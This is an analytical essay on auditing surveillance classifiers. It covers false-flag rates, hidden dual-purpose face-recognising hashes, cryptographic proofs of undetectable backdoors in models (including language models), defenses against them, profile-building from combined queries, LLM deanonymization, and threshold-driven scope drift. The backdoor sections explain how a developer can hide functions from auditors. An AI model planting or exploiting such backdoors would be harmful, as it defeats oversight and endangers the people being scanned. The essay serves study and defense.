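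In a test with roughly one grooming chat for every ten normal ones, 89% of the grooming detector's flags were correct at the stricter threshold. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) also uses this ratio, which it takes from earlier work. If one conversation in 10,000 were grooming, fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

Each false flag lets a stranger review an innocent picture that encryption had kept between its owner and whoever the owner sent it to. At ten seconds a picture, reviewing a million false flags a day would take about 350 people working eight hours each. An abuse investigator testified in a New Mexico trial that Meta's use of AI to flag abuse was inundating investigators with false claims, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. Meta had also disabled an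 Instagram account devoted to a user's dogs, citing child sexual exploitation, and apologised after journalists intervened.

That user could complain because the account had vanished. Kamara, Knodel and colleagues (2021) note in *Outside Looking In* that, after appeals, Facebook restored 10.1 million pieces of content that it had removed during two quarters of 2019. If a reviewer opens a private photograph, sees that it is innocent and closes it, the owner sees no sign of the review and so cannot appeal it.

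### Human analysts

Defenders of classifiers can reply that human analysts apply vague criteria too. In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle's software flagged a message about killing Mexicans. Lurye reports that the girl wrote it as an offensive joke after friends had teased her by calling her Mexican. The software raised the alert, but people made the arrest, and Tennessee requires schools to report any threat of mass violence.

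Trained researchers also disagree. After working out categories together over two rounds, two members of Hartmann's team independently sorted the filters' mistakes by cause. Their agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Testers can at least measure a classifier's error rate, but for rare targets they need many test images. By the 3/n rule, to show that a classifier flags fewer than one innocent image in a million, they must run it on about three million innocent images without a single false flag. Those images would have to resemble the ones on people's phones, which the encryption is meant to hide.

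They would also need labels that people accept. *GLiGuard* (2026) analyses a safety classifier's mistakes and attributes a substantial share of them to labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. The operator may keep the results private. Lurye reports that companies selling school monitoring software closely guard their false-alert rates, and the figures for Lawrence came out through a public records request.

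## Criteria hidden in a classifier on purpose

Google presumably did not mean its comment filter to flag harmless statements about Jewish people, and probably no one at Gaggle decided that portraits in tank tops counted as nudity. But a developer can also deliberately train a classifier to flag something outside its declared scope. Whether an auditor would notice depends on how much of the system they can see and what they already suspect.

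### A hash that recognises one person

The program that computes hashes for image matching may be a trained model, as Apple's NeuralHash was, and it may have learned more than how to recognise copies. Hash matching can seem easier to audit than a trained classifier because an auditor can check the pictures behind the list one by one, but that check does not cover the model. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) imagined a government agency supplying the hashing model for a scanner required by law. They trained models that matched copies of listed images and also recognised the face of one chosen person.

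The researchers picked ten people from a public collection of face photographs and trained one of these dual-purpose models for each person. For comparison, they trained ten ordinary models only to match copies. They tested the models on photographs that were not in the training data.

| Median result | Ordinary models | Dual-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the target that the model flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
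| New photographs of other people that the model matched to the right person | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Quality of copy matching, out of 100 | 59.4 | 59.2 |
| False flags per million everyday images | 2,873 | 2,774 |

A buyer who compared the models on copy matching or false flags could not have told the two kinds apart. Testing them on a few celebrities would not have helped either, because the dual-purpose models had not learned to recognise faces in general. Success varied between targets, with an interquartile range of 18 points around the 67.2% figure. A single model trained to find all ten people still flagged 51.3% of new photographs of them. The researchers trained with 100 photographs of each target. Using 50 worked nearly as well, but performance fell sharply with fewer than 50.

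The scanner can report the target only if the hash list contains an entry that matches the target's face. A politician's portrait among the abuse images would alarm an auditor, but Jain and colleagues found that a single entry is often enough and that the picture behind it can look like any other illegal picture. They used photographs of dogs to stand in for the illegal ones. An auditor could therefore correctly confirm that every picture on the list is illegal and still approve a system that searches for the politician.

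A stricter threshold made little difference. When the researchers set it so that 99% of copy matches should be correct, the dual-purpose models still flagged 65.5% of new photographs of their targets.

The high rate of false flags helped to hide the second function. If a scanner wrongly flags nearly 3,000 images in every million, a few portraits of a politician are unlikely to surprise the people who review them. If the scanner were as accurate as the best perceptual hashes, reviewers might well wonder why the same face kept appearing. But they could be relied on to expose the second function only if they were independent of the agency, and Jain and colleagues assume that the agency itself receives the flagged pictures.

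The researchers argue that even an auditor with the model and the hashes would not suspect the second function, because the model's internal activity looked much the same whether or not a picture contained a face. But they do not claim that the function is undetectable. An auditor who had photographs of the target would see that the system flagged them far more often than photographs of anyone else. Ten photographs of the target would produce about seven flags on average, while an ordinary model would usually produce none. To run this test, the auditor would first have to guess that the second function was to detect a face, and whose face it was.

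### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a dishonest developer could hide something from every possible auditor. In their example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, to get it approved. The firm could then sell this service to applicants. Such a hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

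Their definition of "undetectable" compares the tampered classifier with one that an honest developer would have produced. Call the honest classifier h and the tampered one h*. A test A examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it finds signs of tampering. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test A that runs in a feasible amount of time, the difference

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h*) = 1]|

is negligible. This means that as the security parameter n grows (roughly, as the key gets longer), the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fraction of that form. Under black-box undetectability, the tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because the tester also receives a full description of the model, including every weight.

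The black-box theorem holds for any model, however the developer trained it. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on the same assumption. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The tampered classifier differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding such an input. Even someone who has seen many signed inputs cannot use them to make a new one. But an auditor who could read the weights might find the part that checks signatures, since this construction does not hide it.

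Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for two particular learning methods, both with a single hidden layer:

- **Random Fourier Features** is a method from 2007 in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the weights that follow. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on the same kind of assumption.
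- **Random ReLU networks** also have a random first layer, but of a simpler type of unit that passes on positive values and blocks negative ones. Here the proof assumes that it is hard to detect a faint pattern hidden in a few coordinates of random data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

In both cases the developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The backdoor stays hidden even if the developer hands those numbers over for inspection.

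The white-box backdoors have weaknesses that the black-box one lacks. The key is added to the input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key and reuse it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also points out that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can fool the classifier more effectively than the key holder can. That backdoor therefore gives its owner no special power, even though an auditor could not find it.

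### Ordinary photographs and altered ones

The dual-purpose hash flags ordinary, unaltered photographs of the target. If a friend photographs the target at a party, the friend's phone reports the picture. This would make the hash useful for surveillance, but it also means that an auditor with photographs of the target could expose it.

The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues respond to inputs altered with the key. If tampering changed a classifier's answers on a noticeable share of ordinary photographs, a tester could discover it by trying some. The proofs therefore require the altered inputs to be so rare that practically nobody comes across one by accident. They do not cover a classifier that flags every picture of a protest banner, because a tester could catch it with one picture of the banner.

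In a monitoring system, a backdoor of this kind would give its owner control over individual results. The owner could show a paying abuser how to alter illegal pictures so that the scanner missed them, or send a journalist an innocent picture altered so that the journalist's phone reported it. Strictly speaking, the classifier's criterion would no longer be narrow, because it would include altered versions of innocent pictures. But people with unaltered photographs would be no more likely to be flagged than before.

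*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a case closer to the hashing experiment. An outside company trains a model to pick out suspicious tax returns for the US tax authority, and secretly includes a blacklist of people whose returns the model will probably flag. The people on the list do not alter anything. An auditor who submitted one of their returns would get a flag, but would have to know that the return was honest to see that the flag was wrong.

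The theorems matter most for auditors who can only send queries, as Hartmann and colleagues did with the hate-speech filters. They can measure how a classifier treats the comments or photographs they have, but they cannot rule out a backdoor, however many queries they send. Access to the weights would help with most models, but not with those trained by the two learning methods that the white-box proofs cover.

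### Whether the proofs reach modern models

Neither of those two learning methods resembles a large modern classifier, and since 2024 several groups have tried to extend the white-box result. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers any training method, provided the developer obfuscates the finished model. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. A company might do this for honest reasons, to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes one-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation, and with a further assumption it extends to language models. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. A regulator could avoid the problem by refusing to approve obfuscated models.

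*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for the kinds of image classifier that people use, comparing the tampered model with a slightly randomised copy of the original. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) offers a conjecture for the same kinds of classifier.

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers. The first layer must compress the input using fixed random numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, even a tester with unlimited computing power cannot distinguish tampered networks from untampered ones with an advantage much above √(m/n). For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, that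 limit is about 0.1, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a tester might still do slightly better than guessing.

This backdoor also has a different effect. For any input, the key holder can produce a very different one that the network treats as nearly the same, and under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody else can find such a pair. In a perceptual hash that met the three conditions, the key holder could create a false match between two pictures that look nothing alike. The researchers also suggest an honest use, in which a developer reveals the key to prove who trained a model.

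None of this work proves that a developer can hide a backdoor from inspectors in a large model trained in the usual way. The experiments on image classifiers used small models, and the result for language models is only theoretical. Even so, inspectors might fail to find a backdoor in a large model.

### Proving that the training was honest

One defense is to check the training instead of the finished model. A developer could prove cryptographically that it ran an agreed algorithm on agreed data. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues would pass this check because they change only the random numbers used in training, so the proof has to cover those too. The client could supply the numbers, or the developer could prove that it drew them properly. Several servers could also generate them jointly, which is safe as long as one server is honest.

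Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. It also suits only a client who knows exactly how to train the model but lacks the computers. A client who hires a developer for its expertise has no agreed method to check the training against.

A proof of training might also have exposed the dual-purpose hash, which needed photographs of the target in its training data and an extra training objective. But someone trustworthy would first have to examine the agreed data, and a hundred portraits among a million pictures are easy to miss. If the data include abuse images, very few people may legally look at them.

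### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client could also try to disable any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method called smoothing, which averages the classifier's answers over several copies of the input, each with random noise added. The key holder's alterations then have no effect if they are small compared with the noise. But a developer who knows how much noise to expect can plan for larger alterations, and the noise needed to defeat those may make the classifier useless. Further training by the client may not help either, since the developer can build a network that further training leaves unchanged.

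Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) take a different approach, which they compare to washing hands, because soap removes germs whether or not anybody can see them. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 38. The program computes 7 + 38 = 45 and 5 − 38 = 67 (because −33 wraps round to 67), and then 45 + 67 = 12 (the last two digits of 112). If 7 + 5 is one of the sums the program gets wrong, these steps avoid it. The user repeats the process with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, which is almost certainly right.

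The method works for addition because the answers to some sums determine the answers to others. The researchers proved that it can also remove backdoors from a classifier if the correct labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or one of a class of simple functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that the difference between legal and illegal photographs follows such a rule. The researchers describe their evidence as preliminary and leave the search for broader classes of functions to others.

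Checking each input as it arrives may be easier than judging the whole model beforehand. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker starts with a clean function and receives a randomly chosen input, the trigger. The attacker then changes the function's answers on at most a share ε of all inputs, including the trigger. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

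A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given kind can label in every possible way. A defender with realistic computing power can also win if functions of that kind are easy to learn from examples. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no such defender can win against all programs of moderate size, and neural networks can imitate any of those programs. The game also assumes that the attacker cannot choose the trigger, but an agency looking for a particular politician has already chosen its trigger.

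*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result for auditors about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If the attacker can teach the model a trigger rule with a certain number of labelled examples, a defender who has the weights and as many examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model would not learn it either. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

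The defender still needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, just as an auditor of the dual-purpose hash needs photographs of the target. Kaneko also excludes developers who tamper with the random numbers or write a backdoor directly into the weights. The result would apply to a police force that only labels pictures for someone else's classifier, but an agency that trains its own has other ways to hide a backdoor.

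## How many narrow queries add up to a profile

An operator can learn more about people than any single approval allowed by running many queries, each with a narrow output and a narrow criterion, and combining the answers. This doesn't require hiding anything in a classifier. The one-bit ceiling applies to each yes/no answer separately, and the bits from different questions add up.

### Counting the bits

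Suppose the answer to some question is "yes" for half of all people and "no" for the other half. A second question that is just as even and independent of the first splits both groups in two, so k such questions make 2^k groups. Ten questions make 1,024 groups, and 33 make about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the number of people alive. By chance, some groups would still contain several people and others none, so an authority would need about 40 questions to separate nearly everyone.

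Surveillance classifiers rarely flag half the population. A classifier that flags one person in 1,000 provides about 0.011 bits per person on average, but about 10 bits about anyone it flags. If three independent classifiers of this kind flag the same person, about eight others among eight billion people will have the same three flags on average. With a fourth flag, the chance that any given stranger matches is one in a trillion and the average number of others falls to 0.008, so four flags nearly always single the person out.

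When flags are rare, most people lose very little privacy and a few lose a great deal. If an authority ran 100 independent classifiers of this kind on everyone alive, about 7.2 billion people would receive no flags, and the authority would gain only 0.14 bits about each of them. About 29,000 people would receive four or more flags, but nobody could tell that from the average gain of about 1.1 bits per person.

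Many messaging services already know their users' phone numbers, so an authority may not need 33 bits of information to identify somebody. Each answer to a query then adds information about a known person. Classifiers that detect only their stated targets, such as pill packets, betting slips, pregnancy tests and court letters, could together reveal much of what happened to somebody over a year.

### Overlapping questions and chosen ones

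These sums assume that the answers are independent, and real ones seldom are. If Y₁ to Yₖ are the answers to k questions, the information they carry together is

H(Y₁, …, Yₖ) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂ | Y₁) + … + H(Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁).

Each term measures how unpredictable an answer remains once the earlier answers are known. Suppose one classifier flags betting slips and another flags pictures of racecourses. Each flags one person in 1,000, but one in ten of the people with betting slips also has racecourse pictures. The second flag then adds 3.3 bits instead of 10. If a third and a fourth classifier overlapped with the earlier ones to the same degree, all four flags together would leave about 8,000 people worldwide, while independent flags would leave one.

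An authority that chooses each question after seeing the last answer can make up for this. With 1,000 suspects for a leak, it can find the culprit in ten questions if each one splits the remaining suspects in half. Ten fixed classifiers that each flag one person in 1,000 would return only "no" for about 990 of the suspects. The best next question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict from the answers so far, so a careful authority also avoids questions that overlap with earlier ones. Training a new classifier for every round would be slow, but a model that takes its policy as text, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, needs only a new paragraph of policy.

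### Facebook interests

González-Cabañas, Cuevas and colleagues (2021), in *Unique on Facebook*, measured how fast real, overlapping facts about a person add up. Facebook's software assigns each user interests, such as "Italian food", based on what they do online. Its advertising tool showed how many people shared any combination of up to 25 interests. The researchers took combinations from the interests of 2,390 volunteers and looked up how many of 1.5 billion users shared each one. The tool never reported an audience smaller than 20, so they fitted a curve to the results and extended it down to one person.

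By this estimate, a user's four rarest interests make the user unique with 90% probability. If the interests are picked at random from the user's list, it takes 12 for a 50% chance and 22 for 90%. The median interest in the data had 418,530 followers, about one user in 3,600, so three independent interests of that size would usually single out one user. It takes 22 rather than three partly because interests tend to go together, and partly because a random pick from someone's list is more likely to be popular than obscure.

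In late 2020 the researchers bought 21 advertisements aimed at three of themselves, using different numbers of interests chosen at random from their own. The table shows how many people each advertisement reached.

| Interests used | Researcher 1 | Researcher 2 | Researcher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9,824 | 89,328 | 39,520 |
| 7 | 2,992 | 1,843 | 2,221 |
| 9 | 743 | 1,152 | 749 |
| 12 | 152 | 201 | 1 |
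| 18 | 1 | 92 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine of the advertisements reached their target and nobody else, and Facebook charged €0.12 for all nine. Each ad ran for only 33 hours, so the others may have matched more people than they reached. The attack also depends on knowing a good part of the target's list, which an outsider would have to guess or infer but an authority with its own classifiers would not.

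### Profiles written by language models

Combining such scraps of information used to require either tidy data or a patient investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models instead. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with web search then correctly identified 226 of them and wrongly identified 25, for $1 to $4 a person. The agent would probably identify fewer people who were trying to stay anonymous, since users who link to their own LinkedIn profiles are not trying very hard to do so.

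Another of their experiments shows the accumulation more directly. The researchers split the film comments of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each and had the models match the halves, using only the films discussed and what the users thought of them. When tuned so that 90% of its matches were correct, the system correctly matched 3.1% of the users whose halves shared one film and 48.1% of those whose halves shared ten or more.

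Advertisements are a closer parallel to a classifier's flags, because software decides from private data who sees each one. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guess the characteristics of 891 Australian Facebook users from the 435,000 advertisements they had seen. When the model was given up to two years of browsing sessions instead of a single session of 3 to 50 advertisements, its accuracy rose from 59% to 75% for gender, from 20% to 41% for age (in seven brackets) and from 35% to 40% for the party the user preferred. For income it stayed at 9 or 10%, which is close to chance with twelve brackets, so even thousands of answers may add little if none of them bears on the trait being guessed.

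*Social-HUMINT* (2026) asked 14 people to rate what a language model had inferred about them from their social media, including their career trajectories. Only 13 of the 252 ratings were below 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and people may be generous towards a plausible description of themselves.

### False flags add up too

If 100 independent classifiers each wrongly flag 0.1% of people, about 9.5% of the population (1 − 0.999^100) will get at least one false flag. On a service with 100 million users, that is 9.5 million people. Each classifier would still comply with a legal limit of one wrong flag per thousand people, the kind of limit Garfinkel's procedure relies on. To keep the combined rate at 0.1%, the law would have to limit each classifier to about one wrong flag per 100,000 people.

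An authority could cut the share of people it wrongly pursued to about 0.5% by acting only on people with two or more flags. But this works only if the classifiers make unrelated mistakes. Models trained on similar data may all wrongly flag the same people, such as a nurse who photographs wounds for colleagues. If all 100 classifiers wrongly flagged the same 0.1% of people, the total share of people wrongly flagged would stay at 0.1%, but each of them would have 100 flags, so the authority would be most confident in its cases against them.

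### Totals and noise

Asking only for totals, such as how many people in a town have photographs of a protest, is more cautious but can still expose individuals. If an authority asks for the total for the whole town and then the total for everyone except Alice, the difference shows whether Alice has such photographs. Refusing pairs of questions like these is not enough to protect individuals, and neither is adding a little random error to the totals.

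The general result comes from a 2003 paper by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes the paper's influence. Dinur and Nissim modelled a database as n secret bits, one per person. An attacker asks for totals over random groups of people, receives slightly inaccurate answers, and looks for a set of n bits that fits them all, allowing for the errors. A set that is wrong about many people will give a noticeably wrong total for some groups, so any set that fits must be close to the truth. If the errors are much smaller than √n, the attacker can recover nearly every bit with a feasible amount of computing and a number of questions roughly proportional to n(log n)². For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so, leaving constants aside, errors of a few people in totals in the thousands would protect almost nobody.

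This discovery led to differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect an answer. A randomised procedure M satisfies it with parameter ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, Alice's data can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. By the composition rule, procedures with parameters ε₁ to εₖ together satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε₁ + … + εₖ. Fifty answers at 0.1 each therefore have a total ε of 5, so Alice's data can make any particular set of fifty answers at most about 148 times as likely. If one accepts a small probability that the limit fails, a finer analysis gives a total that grows roughly with √k for small ε.

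Trask and colleagues recommend differential privacy for output privacy, which secure computation does not provide. Differential privacy suits statistics better than flags, because a flag is meant to reveal something about one person. With ε = 0.1, a system reporting a single yes/no answer about Alice could give the true answer only 52.5% of the time, which is too unreliable for police to use.

### Query budgets

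Since the losses add up, the data holder can set a maximum and stop answering when an asker reaches it. Beacon, a working example from genetics, is an international standard for asking whether any genome in a collection contains a particular variant. Someone who already has a target's genetic data can ask about the target's variants one after another. A series of yes answers suggests that the target is in the collection, which may reveal an illness if the collection consists of patients.

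If a variant has frequency f in the population and the collection holds N people, each with two copies of most chromosomes, the chance of a "yes" when the target is absent is 1 − (1 − f)^(2N). In a collection of 1,000 people, a variant with a frequency of one in 10,000 gives a "yes" by chance 18% of the time. Three unrelated variants of this kind would all give a "yes" by chance only 0.6% of the time. An attacker does best to start with rare variants, because a common one nearly always gives a "yes" and so reveals almost nothing about the target.

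*The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant’Ana and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits these attacks. The operator gives each user a separate budget for each person in the collection. A query uses some of the budget for everyone who carries the variant, and uses more if the variant is rare. Repeating a query uses none, because the system returns the stored answer. If a query would exceed the budget for any carrier, the system removes the variant from the results. Suppose no user may gather evidence that would come up by chance less than one time in ten. A user could then get one answer about a given person that had an 18% probability of coming up by chance, but not two, since the probability of both is about 3%. The operator keeps the real limit secret because users working together could plan around it.

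The Portuguese system can estimate how much each answer reveals because public databases list how common the variants are. A company that runs a police force's secret classifier on its users' data may not know how rare the flags will be, or how much they overlap with earlier ones. Counting every answer as one bit would be simple, but it would understate a rare flag that reveals ten bits. If a question is refused, the asker may still be able to work out the answer from related ones. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* cites earlier work that used family ties and correlations between variants to infer hidden genetic information.

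### Drexler's rate control

Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency", applies the idea to security surveillance in *Security without Dystopia*. "Rate control" limits how many queries investigators can make, and "query filtering" restricts what they may ask, with more invasive questions allowed in formal criminal investigations under strict oversight. In his sketch, AI systems inside a secure boundary search rich data for signs of hijackings, bombings or bioterrorism, and may report only specific threat identifiers. Human investigators can make a limited number of queries about a particular case, and more if there is substantial evidence of a serious threat, much as a subpoena would allow.

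Drexler argues that rate control can block mass surveillance, but that depends on what the limit counts. A single query can run a classifier on 100 million phones and return 100 million answers, so a limit of ten queries a year would block very little. A budget for each person, as in the Portuguese system, would be much tighter. Drexler's sketch, though, places the limit on the human investigators and lets the AI systems follow any clue in everybody's data. How intrusive this is would then depend mostly on what those systems treat as a threat.

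Query filtering can check the places and times in a cell-tower search. With a trained classifier, it can check only the label, so a classifier labelled "bomb-making" would pass even if it also flagged chemistry homework.

### Who shares the ledger

Enforcing a query budget requires someone to count the queries, which is difficult because surveillance orders are scattered and courts often seal them. In 2016, Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. The same year, police arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor who had forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

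*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) proposes a public ledger that courts, agencies and companies can add to but not alter. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it and the date the seal expires. The agency posts a commitment to its request for data and a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. A prosecutor who forged an order could not produce a valid proof, because no judge's commitment would match it.

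The courts would also publish totals without revealing any one judge's figures. Each judge splits a number, such as how many orders they issued against Google, into 12 shares and sends one to each of the 12 federal appeals circuits. The circuits then add up the shares by secure computation. The figures stay secret as long as one circuit is honest. In a simulation, the circuits' computation took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. The system can also compute figures such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google's data, but these take much longer.

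These totals would show the public roughly how much surveillance there is, but they would not stop any of it. They count orders, so an order to scan every account would add one to the total, just as an order to read one person's email would. A budget for each person would require the system to link orders that concern the same person. Frankle and colleagues built totals and thresholds across judges, which do not link orders by person.

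They also concede that if an agency and a company conspire, both can post nothing to the ledger. They propose that judges check it when prosecutors present the data as evidence. But no judge will check it if the agency uses the data only as a lead, not as evidence.

A budget also fails when askers keep separate counts. Suppose five agencies may each ask eight independent yes-or-no questions about a person, and each question splits the population in half. Each agency alone can narrow the person down to a group of about 31 million people worldwide, but if the agencies pool their 40 answers, they will nearly always identify one person. Similarly, under the composition rule of differential privacy, five agencies that each have a privacy-loss limit of 1 have a combined limit of 5. A shared ledger would fix this for the agencies that joined it, but it would not cover a foreign agency, a data broker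 or anyone who runs a language model on public posts.

The ledger would also be sensitive, because it would record whom each agency was asking about. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem, in which the overseer becomes another party that could misuse the information. Several institutions could hold the ledger in shares and update it by secure computation, so none could read it alone.

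When scanning happens on a phone, the phone could count the queries, because every operator's queries have to run there. A messaging company, a photo service and a police force would then share one budget. But once the owner sends a photograph to a friend, the friend's phone can scan it too, and would count that query against the friend's budget instead of the owner's.

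## How scope changes after approval: retraining, thresholds and lists

Users can compare hashes of a classifier's weights to check that the model running today is the one an auditor approved last year. But an operator can widen what the system flags without changing the weights. If the weights change, the new hash doesn't show how the change affects what the system flags. Scope drift is a change in what an approved system flags that happens without a new approval. The table lists six ways it can start.

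| What the operator changes | Who sees the change directly | Does the hash of the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers | Yes, after retraining |
| Labelling rules | Developers and the people who label examples | Yes, after retraining |
| Threshold | Whoever sets it | No |
| Hash list | Whoever compiles it | No |
| Policy text given to a language model | Whoever writes it | No |
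| What happens after a flag | Whoever receives the flags | No |

An operator could also commit to the threshold, the list and the policy text, or record them in a public log, but a hash cannot cover what the police do with a flag.

### New examples and new labels

A hash changes completely whether a developer corrects one mislabelled picture or adds 10,000 photographs of protest banners. Abelson and colleagues explain that moderators' decisions on suspect content also help to train the models and adapt them to new types of abuse. If managers tell moderators to be strict about kitchen knives for a month, the next version may flag them even though nobody proposed widening its scope.

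Developers can also keep the same examples and change the instructions for labelling them. Suppose a classifier "detects threats of violence", and its labellers have been marking jokes between friends as harmless. If they were then told to count every mention of killing as a threat, the retrained model would flag far more jokes, even though the training messages and the classifier's name had stayed the same. An auditor who checked only which messages were in the training set would miss the change.

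Sometimes the operator replaces the whole model. British police use face-recognition software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with custody photographs in the Police National Database, and the software got a new search algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that tests the next year found a sevenfold increase in correct matches, and more false positives for women than for men. A hash would have shown that the algorithm was new, but not the increase in correct matches or the difference in false positives.

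### Moving the threshold

A small change to a threshold can have a large effect. Suppose a classifier gives innocent inputs scores that average 0 and target inputs scores that average 3. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, a threshold t flags

1 − Φ(t) of innocent inputs and 1 − Φ(t − 3) of target inputs.

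At a threshold of 3.1, the classifier flags 46% of targets and about 0.1% of innocent inputs. Lowering the threshold to 2.3 raises these rates to 76% and 1.1%, so false flags increase elevenfold without any change to the weights. The next table applies the formula to a million innocent inputs and 1,000 targets.

| Threshold | Targets flagged | Innocent inputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
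|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 460 | 968 | 32% |
| 2.7 | 618 | 3,467 | 15% |
| 2.3 | 758 | 10,724 | 7% |

At a threshold of 3.1, there are about two false flags for every correct one. Lowering it to 2.3 catches 298 more targets but adds 9,756 false flags, or about 33 for each extra target. The ratio rises because the new flags are the least certain ones. A target is 122 times as likely as an innocent input to score 3.1, but only 11 times as likely to score 2.3. An operator could truthfully announce that detection had risen from 46% to 76% and that the model had not changed.

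Lowering the threshold affects some innocent people more than others. If nurses' photographs of wounds score 1 on average instead of 0, the lower threshold raises the share of these photographs that are flagged from 1.8% to 9.7%.

### The British police threshold

The British police searches show how a threshold can change in practice, although they do not run on encrypted data. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned tests of the software from the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they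 were getting fewer leads, and the decision was reversed the following month, according to Wilding and Boffey.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives results for a single version of the software at five thresholds. The test used pictures of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs. In the table below, a false match means the software returned at least one candidate when the person was not in the database.

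| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, everyone | False matches, Black women | False matches, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds the right person in less than 1% more searches but raises the false match rate from 2.7% to 32.6%. The risk falls on people in the database, because an officer may start to treat a wrongly matched person as a suspect.

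The police had an argument for the lower threshold, because they often search with frames from security cameras, whereas the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear. Genuine matches may score lower on poor pictures, so a high threshold could miss more of them than the table suggests. The laboratory notes that the threshold may need tuning to image quality. The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost leads were genuine. Trained staff also check every potential match, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

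The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a detection rate of over 99% at the police's operating setting, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's table. The real database holds about 19 million custody photographs, roughly 100 times as many as the test, so each search has many more chances of a false match.

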